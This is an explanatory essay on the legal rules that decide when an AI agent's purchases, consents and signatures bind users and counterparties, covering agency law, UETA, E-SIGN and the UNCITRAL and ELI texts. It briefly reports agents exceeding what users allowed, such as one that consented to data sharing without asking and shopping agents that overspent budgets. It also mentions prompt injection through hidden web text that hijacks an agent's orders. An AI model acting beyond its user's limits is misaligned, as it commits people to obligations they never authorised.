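# Who Can Give an AI Agent's Actions Binding Effect on Other People

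## What it takes for one party's act to bind another

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person reviewing each one. Companies and private users now have such software order goods, accept terms, make payments, suspend accounts and issue decisions. These acts affect people other than whoever deployed the agent. A shop has to deliver if an order takes legal effect, and a seller loses an account, and perhaps an income, if a suspension does. Whether such acts take legal effect depends mostly on legal ideas much older than the software.

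*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing for the share offering of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company told investors that it is "unclear whether, and under what circumstances" an AI agent's actions create binding obligations for the user or business behind it. That warning covers only the deployer's side of a deal. It does not cover the counterparty, the person whose rights or duties the act would change and who may never have agreed to deal with a machine.

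Here, standing means the recognised entitlement to give an AI agent's act legal effect on someone else. (Lawyers also use the word for the right to bring a lawsuit.) The entitlement belongs to a person or an organisation, not to the software. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality" in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text that countries can adopt as legislation.

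### Powers and liabilities

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished several things that people call a "right". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his four elements as the privilege, the claim, the power and the immunity. Its entry on *Legal Rights* describes his analysis as by far the most widely followed account of the form that rights take.

Only the power and the immunity matter much here. A legal power is the ability to change someone's rights or duties by a voluntary act that the law recognises. Wherever one person holds a power, someone else has what Hohfeld called a liability, meaning exposure to having one's legal position changed, rather than the everyday sense of owing money or being at fault. One of Hohfeld's illustrations was a Virginia statute that made certain men "liable to serve" as jurors. The statute exposed them to a duty that arose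 only once the court and the parties took the required steps.

An ordinary offer works the same way. Suppose Anna writes to Ben offering to sell him her land for $10,000. When the letter arrives, neither owes the other anything, but Ben now has the power to place them both under a contract by posting an acceptance. Anna has the matching liability until she withdraws the offer or it lapses. Hohfeld, who gave this example, noted that if the land is worth $15,000, Ben's power is worth about $5,000 to him before he does anything.

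Strangers usually have no power to bind each other. Ben cannot sell Anna's house, however convincing his paperwork, because he has no power over it and Anna has an immunity against his attempts. Anyone who claims that one person's act binds another therefore has to identify what removed that immunity.

Having a power is also different from being free to use it. If a landowner promises a neighbour never to sell to a certain developer, then sells to that developer anyway, the sale still transfers the land, even though it breaks the promise. The same distinction applies whenever one person acts for another.

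### Where binding effect comes from

Four things can expose a person to the effects of another's act, and they differ a good deal in what they justify.

Consent is the most familiar way for one party's act to bind another. When Anna makes Ben an offer, she agrees to be bound if he accepts. Consent can also cover acts that nobody has yet thought of, as when a trader joins a marketplace whose rules allow the operator to fine members. Consent binds people only within the terms they agreed to.

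Authority comes from a principal, the person on whose behalf someone else acts. An employer who sends a buyer to an auction is bound by the buyer's bids. This resembles consent, since the employer chose to send the buyer, but the employer let the buyer agree to the particular lot and price. This kind of authority can bind only the principal who gave it.

A statute, a general rule of law or a public office can empower one party to bind another without the other's consent. A sheriff holding a court's writ, for example, can sell a debtor's property over the debtor's objection. In Hohfeld's example, a traveller could place an innkeeper under a duty to provide a room by properly asking for one and offering to pay, and the innkeeper could generally avoid this only by leaving the business. Public bodies that use software to decide cases rely on this kind of power, and they must stay within the terms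 of the law that grants it.

Practical control over a system that enforces itself differs from the other sources of binding effect. A landlord can lock out a tenant, a platform can disable a seller's account, and a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that moves assets when its conditions are met) can transfer tokens away from their holder, all without a court's approval. But these results don't settle whether the tenant, the seller or the former token holder had a right that was violated.

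Hohfeld used the example of a shrimp salad to show that observing an act isn't enough to determine its legal effect. The salad's owners tell a guest that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't promise not to interfere. One of them then holds the dish so tightly that the guest gets nothing. The guest has no complaint, because nobody owed him the salad. If he had bought it, the same grip would have wronged him. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to look for consent, authority or a rule of law.

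Control still matters to the people affected, because it determines who has to go to court. A party must sue to get what it is owed unless it has control, in which case it can take what it is owed and wait for the other side to sue. The other side often won't sue over a small sum, so control can bind a person permanently in practice without giving the controller standing.

### Acting through another person

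Agency law deals with authority and typically involves three parties: the principal, the legal agent who acts for the principal, and the third party with whom the agent deals. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, the principal must show a wish that the agent act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must consent to do so. If a woman asks her brother to sell her car and he agrees, she becomes a principal and he becomes her legal agent. Kleinberger's textbook (2011) says computer programs cannot be legal agents, but that does not settle how far agency rules might apply to AI agents by analogy.

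**Actual authority** is authority that the principal gave the agent. An agent has it when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the act. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of asking someone to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier. Because choosing one is part of the job, the agent has implied authority to do so. If you also require delivery by 10 a.m. for no more than $100, an agent who pays UPS $95 when the postal service would have charged $75 has probably stayed within authority, since paying for reliability is sensible. An agent who pays $150 has exceeded it and may have to cover the extra $50.

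**Apparent authority** depends on what the principal has led the third party to believe. Riedl and Desai describe an employee with the title "VP of Operations" and a matching business card. A supplier who relies on these signs can hold the company to a large contract even if the company never allowed the employee to make it. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that actual authority rests on the agent's reasonable belief and apparent authority on the third party's, and that both beliefs must trace back to the principal. Courts in England, Australia and other Commonwealth countries usually call apparent authority "ostensible" authority.

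The rule applies only when the appearance of authority traces back to the principal. A fraudster who prints his own business cards binds only himself, because the company did nothing to make the cards believable. But a company that dismisses its buyer without telling its suppliers can still be bound by the buyer's orders. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts as long as the third party can reasonably believe in it. A dismissed buyer who places one more order breaches a duty to the company but still binds it. Like Hohfeld's landowner, the buyer has the power to act without having permission.

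**Ratification** authorizes an act retroactively. Suppose a shop assistant with no authority to buy vehicles orders a second-hand van in the shop's name. The owner could refuse the order, but after learning the price and the van's condition, writes to the dealer to confirm it. The shop is now bound as if the assistant had held actual authority from the start. In *Ratification*, DeMott describes the doctrine as a one-sided expression of assent by the principal, useful in practice and "somewhat ragged from the perspective of theory". It is ragged because one party's later decision changes the legal character of a past act.

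Courts therefore set demanding conditions for ratification. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal who knows all the relevant events. Ratification also applies only to the acts of someone who acted, or claimed to act, as the principal's agent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reports a case about a marketing firm that bought lists of phone numbers and sent out an unlawful text-message advertisement. The plaintiff sued five other defendants instead of the firm, arguing that they had ratified the message, but the argument failed under this rule.

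### Validity, attribution and liability for harm

Disputes about AI agents often conflate three questions: whether an act is valid, whose act it is, and who pays if it causes harm.

Suppose a hotel's purchasing software orders 4,000 towels when the manager expected 400. Attribution is the question of whose order this was, and the likely answer is the hotel's. Validity is the question of whether the order produced a binding contract, which may depend on whether the supplier noticed that something was wrong and on the ordinary rules about mistake. Liability for harm is the question of who finally bears the cost of the 3,600 unwanted towels. Even if the hotel must pay the supplier, it may be able to recover the money from the company that sold it the software.

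UNCITRAL's model law treats the three separately. Under one article, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it, though it may be invalid for other reasons. Another article links a system's output to a person, but the guide stresses that this only identifies the person behind the output. Other law determines the legal consequences, including who pays. Businesses can settle these matters in advance rather than leave them to a court, and the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* offer clauses on validity, enforceability, attribution and risk-sharing.

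The answers to these questions can differ in any combination. If a delivery driver knocks down a cyclist while working, the employer is liable for the injury, although nobody authorised the collision and it formed no contract. If someone signs for a company without actual or apparent authority, the company may not be bound by the deal, but the signer may still owe the other side compensation, because the law treats anyone who acts as an agent as vouching for their own authority.

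The most damaging confusion in this field is to assume that whoever is responsible for an AI agent's actions also has the power to bind others through them. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The ruling made the airline answerable to a customer but gave it no new power over customers. More generally, a company does not gain the right to impose its software's decisions on others by accepting full blame for the software.

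### What a user can and cannot authorise

When a user tells an AI agent to buy running shoes for up to $80, an order within those limits can commit the user to pay, whatever the precise legal theory. The agent still has no power to make the shop sell, because a principal can pass on only the authority they have, and the user never had that power.

If the shop has made a firm offer, the user already has the power to accept it, and the AI agent's click can exercise that power. The shop is then bound through its own consent. More often, common-law courts treat a price on a website as an invitation to customers to make offers. In that case the order is the user's offer, and the shop can either decline it or bind the user by accepting it.

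Some counterparties refuse in advance to deal with AI agents. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts, in part because there is no agreed standard for establishing what the customer authorised. A customer's permission, even if genuine, does not by itself oblige the bank to deal with the agent, though the bank's duties to the customer may limit its freedom to refuse. A valid login or digital credential can prove that a system let the agent in, but not that the right person gave it legal authority or that the other party agreed to anything.

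When a user's AI agent places an order online, the shop's software often accepts it without anyone at the shop agreeing to it at the time. Any consent by the shop must then come from what its software did, so the law needs a rule for when a machine's act counts as the act of the person using it.

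## How statutes attribute a machine's acts and signatures to a person

In the United States, that rule comes mainly from state law. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts legislation for states to adopt, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999. Gabriel (2000), who sat on the drafting committee, wrote that the act was meant to follow UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, and that twenty-three states had adopted it by December 2000. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have now adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. New York has its own statute on electronic signatures and records.

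A court considering an order placed by an AI agent would first ask whether UETA covers the software, then whether a contract could form without a human, and finally whose act the order was.

### The American rule: software as a tool

UETA calls the software an "electronic agent", a term that covers a program "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without a person reviewing what it does. The program doesn't have to be intelligent. The drafters' examples were a bookseller's website and a car maker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* applies the same definition to AI shopping agents and concludes that they could qualify.

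The drafters wrote in their official comments that an electronic agent is a tool, despite its name, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what they were doing or looked at the terms they reached. A person and an electronic agent can also form one, for instance when the person clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the purchase. The drafters wrote that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine", meaning that the intention came earlier, when someone set the machine up and put it to work. This was their answer to the traditional objection that a contract needs intention on both sides and a machine has none.

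The section removes an objection and does little more. Ordinary contract law still decides whether the parties reached an agreement and on what terms. The drafters gave the example of a visitor who opens a website that lets everybody in without asking them to accept anything. The site's software has responded to the visitor, but no legal relationship exists. If the visitor has to click "I agree" under a list of conditions, the click can bind. (UETA also applies only where the parties have agreed to deal electronically.)

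Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". That wording alone gives little guidance on machines, but under the comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. The comments give three examples: a person types their name in an emailed purchase order, an employee with authority types it for them, or a computer programmed to reorder stock sends an order with the person's name on it. In all three, the order and the signature are attributable to that person.

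A party can prove attribution with any kind of evidence, including PINs, letterheads and past dealings. Evidence that a security procedure worked, such as a login check or a cryptographic key, is often the best available, but UETA does not presume attribution from it. A retailer that shows an order came through a customer's account with the right password has good evidence that the customer placed it, but the customer can respond with evidence of forgery or hacking. Attribution establishes only whose act the order was. The order's effect depends on the circumstances, any agreement between the parties and other law, including a special rule in section 10 for some mistakes.

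In their comment on section 9, the drafters explained that the rule stops anyone attributing a record to a machine "as opposed to the person operating or programing the machine". The car maker both operated and programmed its stock system. An AI agent often involves one company that trained the model, another that built the service around it and a customer who typed a request. UETA has no rule for choosing among them, although a tool "of" somebody most naturally means the customer's tool.

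In 1999, the drafters wrote that electronic agents might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. That remark helps to bring AI agents within the statute, but it doesn't explain how far the user is responsible for what those agents do.

### The condition in the federal statute

Congress passed the E-SIGN Act, a law on electronic contracts, in June 2000. States can largely displace E-SIGN by adopting the official text of UETA, so it matters most in New York and in states that have altered that text. Under E-SIGN, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

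The rule's effect depends almost entirely on that condition, which Congress did not define. TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents for the web, reports that the Senate committee treated attribution in an earlier version of the bill as a matter for existing common-law principles. A seller who relies on E-SIGN must therefore first establish attribution on some other basis. The federal rule then protects the seller only against the argument that no human was involved.

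This mattered little while programs did only what someone had specified. TinyFish describes a study accepted for the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, in which researchers asked an AI agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also consented, without checking with anyone, to sharing the user's data for personalised advertising because it inferred that the step was required.

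If the agent is simply a tool, its consent to data sharing was the user's act, because the user set the tool going. If attribution depends on what the user authorised, the answer is less clear. The user asked only for a subscription, but if the website really did make data sharing a condition of subscribing, agreeing to it might have been an implied part of the job, as choosing a courier is part of sending a parcel. The words "legally attributable" fit either approach.

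Attributing an order to the user is even harder when an attacker has hijacked the agent. The attacker can hide text on a web page that the agent reads as an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. The resulting order comes from the user's software and account, with a valid login, although the attacker chose what to buy.

UETA's drafters had apparently received a proposal for such cases. According to TinyFish, a preliminary working-group memorandum of 1999 suggested treating an agent's operations as the user's acts while keeping defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final Section 9 does not list these defences. The committee may have rejected them or may have thought that other law already supplied them. The comments at least partly support the second explanation for hijacking, since they allow evidence that a hacker intervened.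 They also leave errors by the electronic agent mostly to the general law of mistake.

The finished statute has no obvious place for a defence of lack of authority, because a tool, unlike a legal agent, can't exceed its authority. In the same year, *Spirits in the Material World* (Kerr, 1999), a Canadian study of software intermediaries, proposed binding users through the authority they confer on the software, which would make the limits of that authority matter.

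Scholars disagree about which approach should govern. As TinyFish summarises it, the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take the strict position that contract law judges people by their outward conduct, so someone who deploys a contracting agent can't use ignorance of what it did as a defence. This is persuasive in the subscription case, where nothing looked odd to the website's operator, but less so for the hijacked order, particularly if the shop that received the order also planted the hidden text. Under a competing view, losses from the most unpredictable bargaining by AI agents would fall under the law of civil wrongs instead of contract law.

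### The international model law

UNCITRAL's 2024 model law addresses some gaps in the American statutes. Article 5 protects contracts formed without human review, much as section 14 of UETA does, but it also covers acts done later under the contract. If an insurer's system rejects a claim, or a buyer's system names the place of delivery, nobody can treat the message as void solely because no human reviewed it. The insurer may still have been wrong to reject the claim, and if the contract requires a human to take part, the other party can object that none did.

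Article 7 first attributes a system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on, such as one in a framework contract or in platform rules they have both accepted. That procedure also governs the steps that led up to the contract. If they have not agreed on one, the article attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

According to UNCITRAL's guide, a machine's action is attributed to the person with the strongest link to it, judged objectively. A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the particular action, who benefited, what kind of contract it was, and what is usual in the trade or between the parties. The person doesn't have to know about each operation, and their actual state of mind is irrelevant. They can't avoid attribution just because the action surprised them, although countries can add an optional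 article that limits the other side's right to rely on some unexpected actions.

This is an advance on UETA's "operating or programing". Earlier international texts were written on the assumption that each party programmed or ran its own system, or had someone do so on its behalf. The drafters of the 2024 law assumed that parties would often use other people's systems, over which they had limited control. They also considered a separate rule on what a party "intends" or "knows" when a machine acts for it. Some proposed looking at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it to use. They left this to judges, because a party's state of mind matters for such different reasons across legal systems.

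Under Article 10, a party can't escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise. A shop whose pricing software breaches consumer law is in the same position as one whose manager set the same prices by hand.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is a comparable statute for lawsuits over harm. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability and point to the fault of others. The statute doesn't make an AI system's purchases binding contracts, so a seller suing for the price of an unwanted order would still have to show that the order was attributable to the buyer.

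Countries appear slow to enact the model law. In their draft *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (May 2026) name no country that has enacted it, and they expect legislation to take time because lawmakers have other priorities. The 1996 model law on electronic commerce had reached more than 90 countries by 2024, so a slow start need not mean failure.

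One article of the 1996 text let the recipient of a message rely on it in some cases even if an unauthorised person had sent it. In a note on merging its electronic commerce texts, UNCITRAL (2026) says few countries enacted that part, perhaps because it decided who bore the risk as well as who sent the message. UNCITRAL also raises the possibility of extending the 2024 attribution rule beyond contracts. The merged text would also cover trade-related dealings with public bodies, such as customs authorities.

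### Who "uses" a shopping agent?

Suppose Leila tells a shopping agent to buy her a coffee machine for less than £200. One company developed the agent's AI model. Another hosts the agent on its platform, stores Leila's card details and earns a commission from shops. The agent orders one for £185, and Leila refuses to pay.

The developer has the weakest link to this order, because it shaped how the model behaves in general but had no part in the purchase. The platform has a stronger link, because it decides which shops the agent can reach and when the agent must stop and ask, and it makes money from the sale. If control were the only test, the platform might well be the user.

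The words "for that purpose" point to Leila, because she uses the system to buy a coffee machine, while the platform runs it to provide a service to its customers. The type of contract also points to her, since the shop is selling a kitchen appliance for delivery to her home. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the test does not depend on who operates the system.

If the platform instead buys coffee machines in its own name and resells them, the platform is using the system to buy. If Leila is shopping for her employer, she may still be the user, but agency law, which the model law leaves in place, decides whether her employer is a party to the sale.

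Suppose the agent adds a £60 warranty that Leila never mentioned, because the platform has tuned it to favour products that pay commission. The platform controlled that setting and took much of the benefit, but the guide attaches no weights to its factors. Attributing the warranty to the platform would have the odd result of making it the buyer of a warranty on Leila's coffee machine. A court would more likely attribute the whole order to Leila and then ask whether contract law releases her from the warranty. She might also have a claim against the platform, and the model law would not affect that claim.

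If a thief logs in to Leila's account and sends the agent shopping, the thief is the one using the system. Proving who was at the keyboard is a matter of authentication, which article 7 does not cover. With prompt injection, Leila is still using the agent to shop. The guide mentions interference by third parties as one cause of unexpected actions, which suggests that the order remains hers unless another rule releases her from it. So the test can attribute the order to the thief in one fraud and to Leila in the other, though the two look much the same on her bank statement.

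### European rules for consumers and businesses

The European Law Institute, a non-profit that drafts proposals for legal reform, published model rules in May 2025 for consumers who use what it calls digital assistants. The rules are proposals for legislators and have no legal force of their own. They distinguish the contract under which a consumer obtains the assistant from the contracts the consumer then makes with its help.

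On the first contract, the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes a duty under article 6 to keep the consumer in control. The supplier must have the assistant ask for confirmation or give the consumer a chance to object, or let the consumer opt out entirely. Other articles cover conflicts of interest, such as the platform's commission in Leila's case, and require a supplier to warn users about trading partners it knows to be problematic.

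For the second contract, article 22 limits attribution when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Leila could argue that nobody who asks for a coffee machine expects a £60 warranty, so the warranty was never her act. Under the UNCITRAL text, the fact that an action was unexpected is not enough by itself to defeat attribution, and any relief must come from another rule. Under the optional article in that text, what the shop knew or should have known is also relevant.

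The difference matters most to an innocent shop, which may be unable to tell a sensible order from a malfunction. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders at the webinar. Tang also questioned whether treating digital assistants as tools differed from agency law, given how many of the rules resemble it. The point seems fair, because a limit based on reasonable expectations has much the same effect as a limit on authority. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission praised the rules for their legal certainty but warned that some obligations could be rigid enough to hold back innovation.

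Businesses can agree on attribution by contract without waiting for legislation. The draft terms by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, which the institute had not approved as of 28 May 2026, are clauses that two companies can put in a framework contract or an online marketplace can put in its rules. The main attribution clause makes each party bear the legal effects of the systems it uses, with options for unexpected outcomes. The parties also promise not to challenge a contract solely because no human supervised it. The drafters acknowledge that a clause can't make a contract legally valid. It can stop one party from raising that objection against the other, but it has no effect on outsiders.

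The parties can also restrict which software counts as an "eligible" system. They might list approved products, set technical or functional requirements, or accept anything suitable for the task. The restriction raises the awkward question of what happens when one side uses an ineligible system.

Take a bakery chain that has agreed with its flour supplier to order only through a listed program. A manager tries out a new AI agent instead, and it orders nine tonnes of flour. The draft gives the parties three ways to deal with this in advance:

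- **Option A** takes the order outside the agreed terms. General law then decides whether it binds the bakery, and the supplier is back with the uncertainty that the terms were meant to remove.
- **Option B** makes the use of the new agent a breach of contract. The supplier can seek the usual remedies for breach, but the clause doesn't settle whether the bakery has bought the flour.
- **Option C** makes the bakery bear the legal effects of the order and compensate the supplier for any resulting losses. The parties can add that the bakery may not plead an unexpected outcome.

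Option C protects the supplier best, which is sensible because the bakery chose to use software the supplier had never accepted. But a supplier who notices that nine tonnes must be a mistake could try to hold the bakery to it anyway, so the ordinary law of mistake would still matter.

### When software's mark counts as a signature

Many contracts need no signature. Where the law requires one, UETA accepts any electronic sound, symbol or process linked to a record, if a person executed or adopted it with the intent to sign. A typed name or a click on "I agree" can be enough. "Person" includes companies but not software, so an AI agent can't sign for itself, though it can apply a mark that counts as someone else's signature.

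The intent to sign can come before the document exists. In the drafters' example of the computer that reorders stock, nobody sees the purchase order before it goes out, yet the name printed on it is the owner's signature. The owner decided in advance that orders of this kind should go out under that name. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent told to buy paper for the office each month and sign the order forms. It is much weaker if the agent signs a five-year lease on a photocopier, because it is hard to say that the user, who meant to sign orders for paper, also meant to sign a lease.

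The drafters pointed out that a person may use a private cryptographic key to sign a document, or merely to gain access to a system with no intention of signing anything. Many users give an AI agent a password or key so that it can log in, and that alone doesn't show that they wanted it to sign contracts. The signature rule that UNCITRAL proposes to carry into its merged text similarly requires a method that identifies the person and indicates that person's intention about the information.

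English courts have already considered a simple form of automatic signing, the email header or footer. In *Mehta v J Pereira Fernandes* (2006), the judge held that an email address was not a signature when the email system had inserted it at the top of the message. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), the judge accepted an automatic footer with a solicitor's name and contact details as a signature on an agreement to transfer land. Somebody had deliberately set up the footer, the solicitor knew the software would add it, and the recipient would naturally have read it as a sign-off.

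American courts disagree about whether an automatically added name counts as a signature on an email. In *Cunningham v Zurich American Insurance* (2011), a Texas appeals court declined to treat an email's signature block as a signature without evidence that the sender had typed it on purpose or meant it as a signature. A New York appeals court took the opposite approach to lawyers' email settlements in *Matter of Philadelphia Insurance Indemnity Co. v Kendall* (2021). It relied on the decision to press "send" and gave no weight to whether the name was typed or filled in automatically.

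These cases give limited help to people who rely on an AI agent's signature. In *Neocleous* and *Kendall*, a person wrote the message and chose to send it, and the software added only the name. An AI agent may write the message, add the name and send it, so that the user's only decision was to set up the agent. The stock-ordering example shows that such a decision can be enough for routine orders. For anything unusual, a careful counterparty would want evidence that the user intended the agent to sign documents of that kind.

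### Acts that need a person

Some acts require more than an attributable signature. Section 11 of UETA lets a notary sign electronically but leaves the notary's other duties intact. In the drafters' example of a land contract, the notary still has to be in the room with the buyer, check the buyer's identity and swear to it. Many states have since allowed notaries to do this by video, but the buyer still has to appear on the call personally. Sending an AI agent instead would defeat the purpose of the identity check.

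Deeds in England can raise a similar difficulty. An individual who signs one normally needs a witness. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, concluded in 2019 that the witness must be physically present, even if both sign electronically.

UETA and E-SIGN both exclude wills, so whether a will can be electronic depends on other law. Some states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Wills Act, which requires the person making the will to sign it, or another individual to sign at that person's direction and in their physical presence. An "individual" in American statutes is a human being, so an AI agent can draft the will but cannot sign it for its user.

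## Whether agency law applies when the agent is software

Statutes on electronic contracts allow software to bind its user to a contract, but they give little help when the software goes beyond what the user allowed. If a person buying on someone else's behalf overspends, a court asks what authority that person had or seemed to have. Lawyers disagree about whether that question makes sense for software.

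Suppose a furniture workshop tells its AI purchasing agent to restock oak and spend no more than $10,000. The agent sends a timber merchant a $14,000 order in the workshop's name. The merchant, who doesn't know about the cap, accepts. Does the workshop have to pay?

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a study in which AI agents shopping online for a mobile phone paid well over the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time. The figure rose towards 20% when the user set a mid-range budget.

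There are three main accounts of who should be bound. If the software is a tool, the order is the workshop's own act. If courts treat the software like a legal agent, whether the workshop is bound depends on what it authorised or appeared to authorise. Alternatively, the law could put the risk on whoever deploys the software, judging that party by how its conduct appears to others. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found a similar division between authors who discuss such systems as goal-pursuing tools and those who discuss them as agents of a principal.

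### Software as a tool

Under section 1.04 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, only a person can be a principal or a legal agent, and a person in this sense must be able to hold rights and owe duties. This includes companies but not computer programs, which the official comment classes as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, the legal consequences for its user are the same as for any other faulty instrument, even if nobody foresaw the fault. The comment dates from 2006 and describes the position "at present", so its drafters did not rule out a change.

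On this account, the workshop owes $14,000. The cap was a private setting on its own equipment, and questions of authority don't apply to equipment. The workshop may still have a defence under the law of mistake or a claim against the company that supplied the software.

Treating the software as a tool appeals to merchants because they can rely on an order as placed. Courts have also found this approach easy to apply. Singapore's courts treated trading programs as mere machines in *Quoine v B2C2*, and the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit has described an AI agent as a tool.

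An early American example is the Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals' decision in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972). Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed because he hadn't paid the premium. At about 12:45 one morning in October 1969, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for a new premium and told State Farm's local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. State Farm's computer then issued a notice that reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, before the accident.

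The court held that State Farm had to cover the accident. State Farm had argued that it never intentionally gave up its right to refuse cover, because the reinstatement was the unavoidable result of a computer process. The court said, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and reasoned that a computer follows the information and directions that people supply.

The court decided the case on waiver, which means knowingly giving up a right. That is a narrower ground than the general rule about machines that the sentence suggests. Several State Farm employees knew about the accident by 6 October, four days before the notice went out. Until 18 November, nobody told Bockhorst that he definitely had no cover. He had hidden nothing from the company. The human staff's knowledge was therefore central to the result, and the workshop's staff had no comparable knowledge when their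 AI agent sent its order. The workshop's position would be closer to State Farm's if its manager saw the merchant's confirmation and said nothing while the merchant cut and delivered the wood.

The court's description of computers also fits an AI agent less well than it fitted an insurer's billing system. The American legal scholar Lauren Scholz, whom Gilbert + Tobin quote, argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intention to support a contractual promise. An instruction to reorder 50 planks whenever stock falls below 20 leaves the machine almost nothing to work out, while "Keep us supplied with oak" leaves it to work out the quantity, the price and the seller. If the user's intention is inferred from setting up the machine, there is much less of it to infer from the vaguer instruction.

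### Borrowing the rules on authority

Under the American Law Institute's position, an AI agent can't be a legal agent in the full sense, but courts can still apply the rules on authority by analogy. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White argued that courts could treat contracting programs as agents of their users without first making them legal persons. Scholz makes a similar proposal for what she calls "constructive agents", meaning software that the law would treat as an agent for a limited purpose even though it isn't one.

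Roman law similarly required a master who put a slave in charge of a shop to honour the deals the slave made in that business, even though the slave had no legal personality. The master could limit this liability by displaying a clear notice where customers would see it.

Several modern rules also apply without any inquiry into the agent's mind. Apparent authority depends on what the principal did and what the third party reasonably believed. The American Law Institute's definition covers "an agent or other actor", although its drafters were presumably thinking of former employees and people who falsely claim to represent someone. Ratification depends on what the principal does afterwards. Actual authority is harder to apply to software, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. A court would have to ask instead how a reasonable reader would understand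 the user's instructions.

With that adjustment, actual authority is easy to assess in the workshop's case. A $10,000 cap does not authorize a $14,000 order, although authority might be arguable if delivery charges pushed an order to $10,150.

The outcome then depends on apparent authority. If the workshop had introduced the agent to the merchant as its purchasing system and had paid for two earlier orders of about $13,000, the merchant could reasonably believe that a $14,000 order was authorized too. The workshop would have to pay, because a limit it had not disclosed would not undo the impression it had created. If the merchant had never dealt with the workshop and had only the order to rely on, its case would be much weaker. People in business have a rough idea of what a head of purchasing may spend, but there is no established custom for purchasing software.

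The workshop could still ratify the order by confirming it. Keeping and using the wood after learning the price would normally have the same effect.

Agency law and the tool account conflict if the agent's message to the merchant includes the sentence "I am authorised to spend up to $20,000." Under agency law, an agent's own claim can't create apparent authority. But if the software is a tool, the sentence is the workshop's statement, and the merchant can rely on it. Courts can't sensibly apply both approaches to the same message, because the rules on authority require separating the user's conduct from the software's output, and the tool account doesn't allow that separation.

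Chopra and White also distinguished errors by their source. A user may specify the task badly, software with some discretion may wrongly infer what the user would accept, or the program may malfunction. Breaking an explicit cap looks like a malfunction. If the workshop had asked for "about $10,000 worth, but use your judgement", the same order might be a bad inference within loosely defined authority. With agents built on language models, the merchant will rarely be able to tell which kind of error occurred, and the workshop may struggle too.

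The analogy fails most clearly when someone has to bear a loss. Riedl and Desai point out that agency law disciplines human agents by making them liable, and software can't pay damages or go to prison. If a human buyer overspent, the buyer might have to compensate the workshop or the merchant, but an AI agent has no money to compensate them with.

Courts could fill that gap by making the deployer guarantee whatever authority its software claims. The merchant could then recover from the workshop even without apparent authority, so the limits on authority would protect the workshop very little. Others have suggested making autonomous AI systems legal persons, as companies are. Mortimer, a Canadian commentator cited by Gilbert + Tobin, objects that companies could then use the systems as scapegoats. Personhood also would not help the merchant much unless the system had to hold assets or insurance.

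### Putting the risk on the deployer

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin note that much of the law depends on intentions, which AI programs lack. They propose holding the people and companies that design and deploy these programs to objective standards, so that nobody can reduce a legal duty by replacing a human with a machine. For contracts, the standard would be the deployer's outward conduct.

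The workshop used a system to buy wood, and the system sent a normal-looking order in the workshop's name. A reasonable merchant would read it as the workshop's order, so the workshop owes $14,000. The tool account gives the same result, but here the merchant's point of view matters from the beginning. If the merchant had seen the cap, it could not reasonably have thought the workshop was agreeing to spend more.

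A further, economic argument for this is that the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The workshop chose the agent, could have tested it on small orders and could have required a manager to approve anything above $10,000. The merchant could do none of this. When the user is a consumer and the seller is a large online retailer that could easily add a confirmation step for unusual orders, the same principle would sometimes favour the user.

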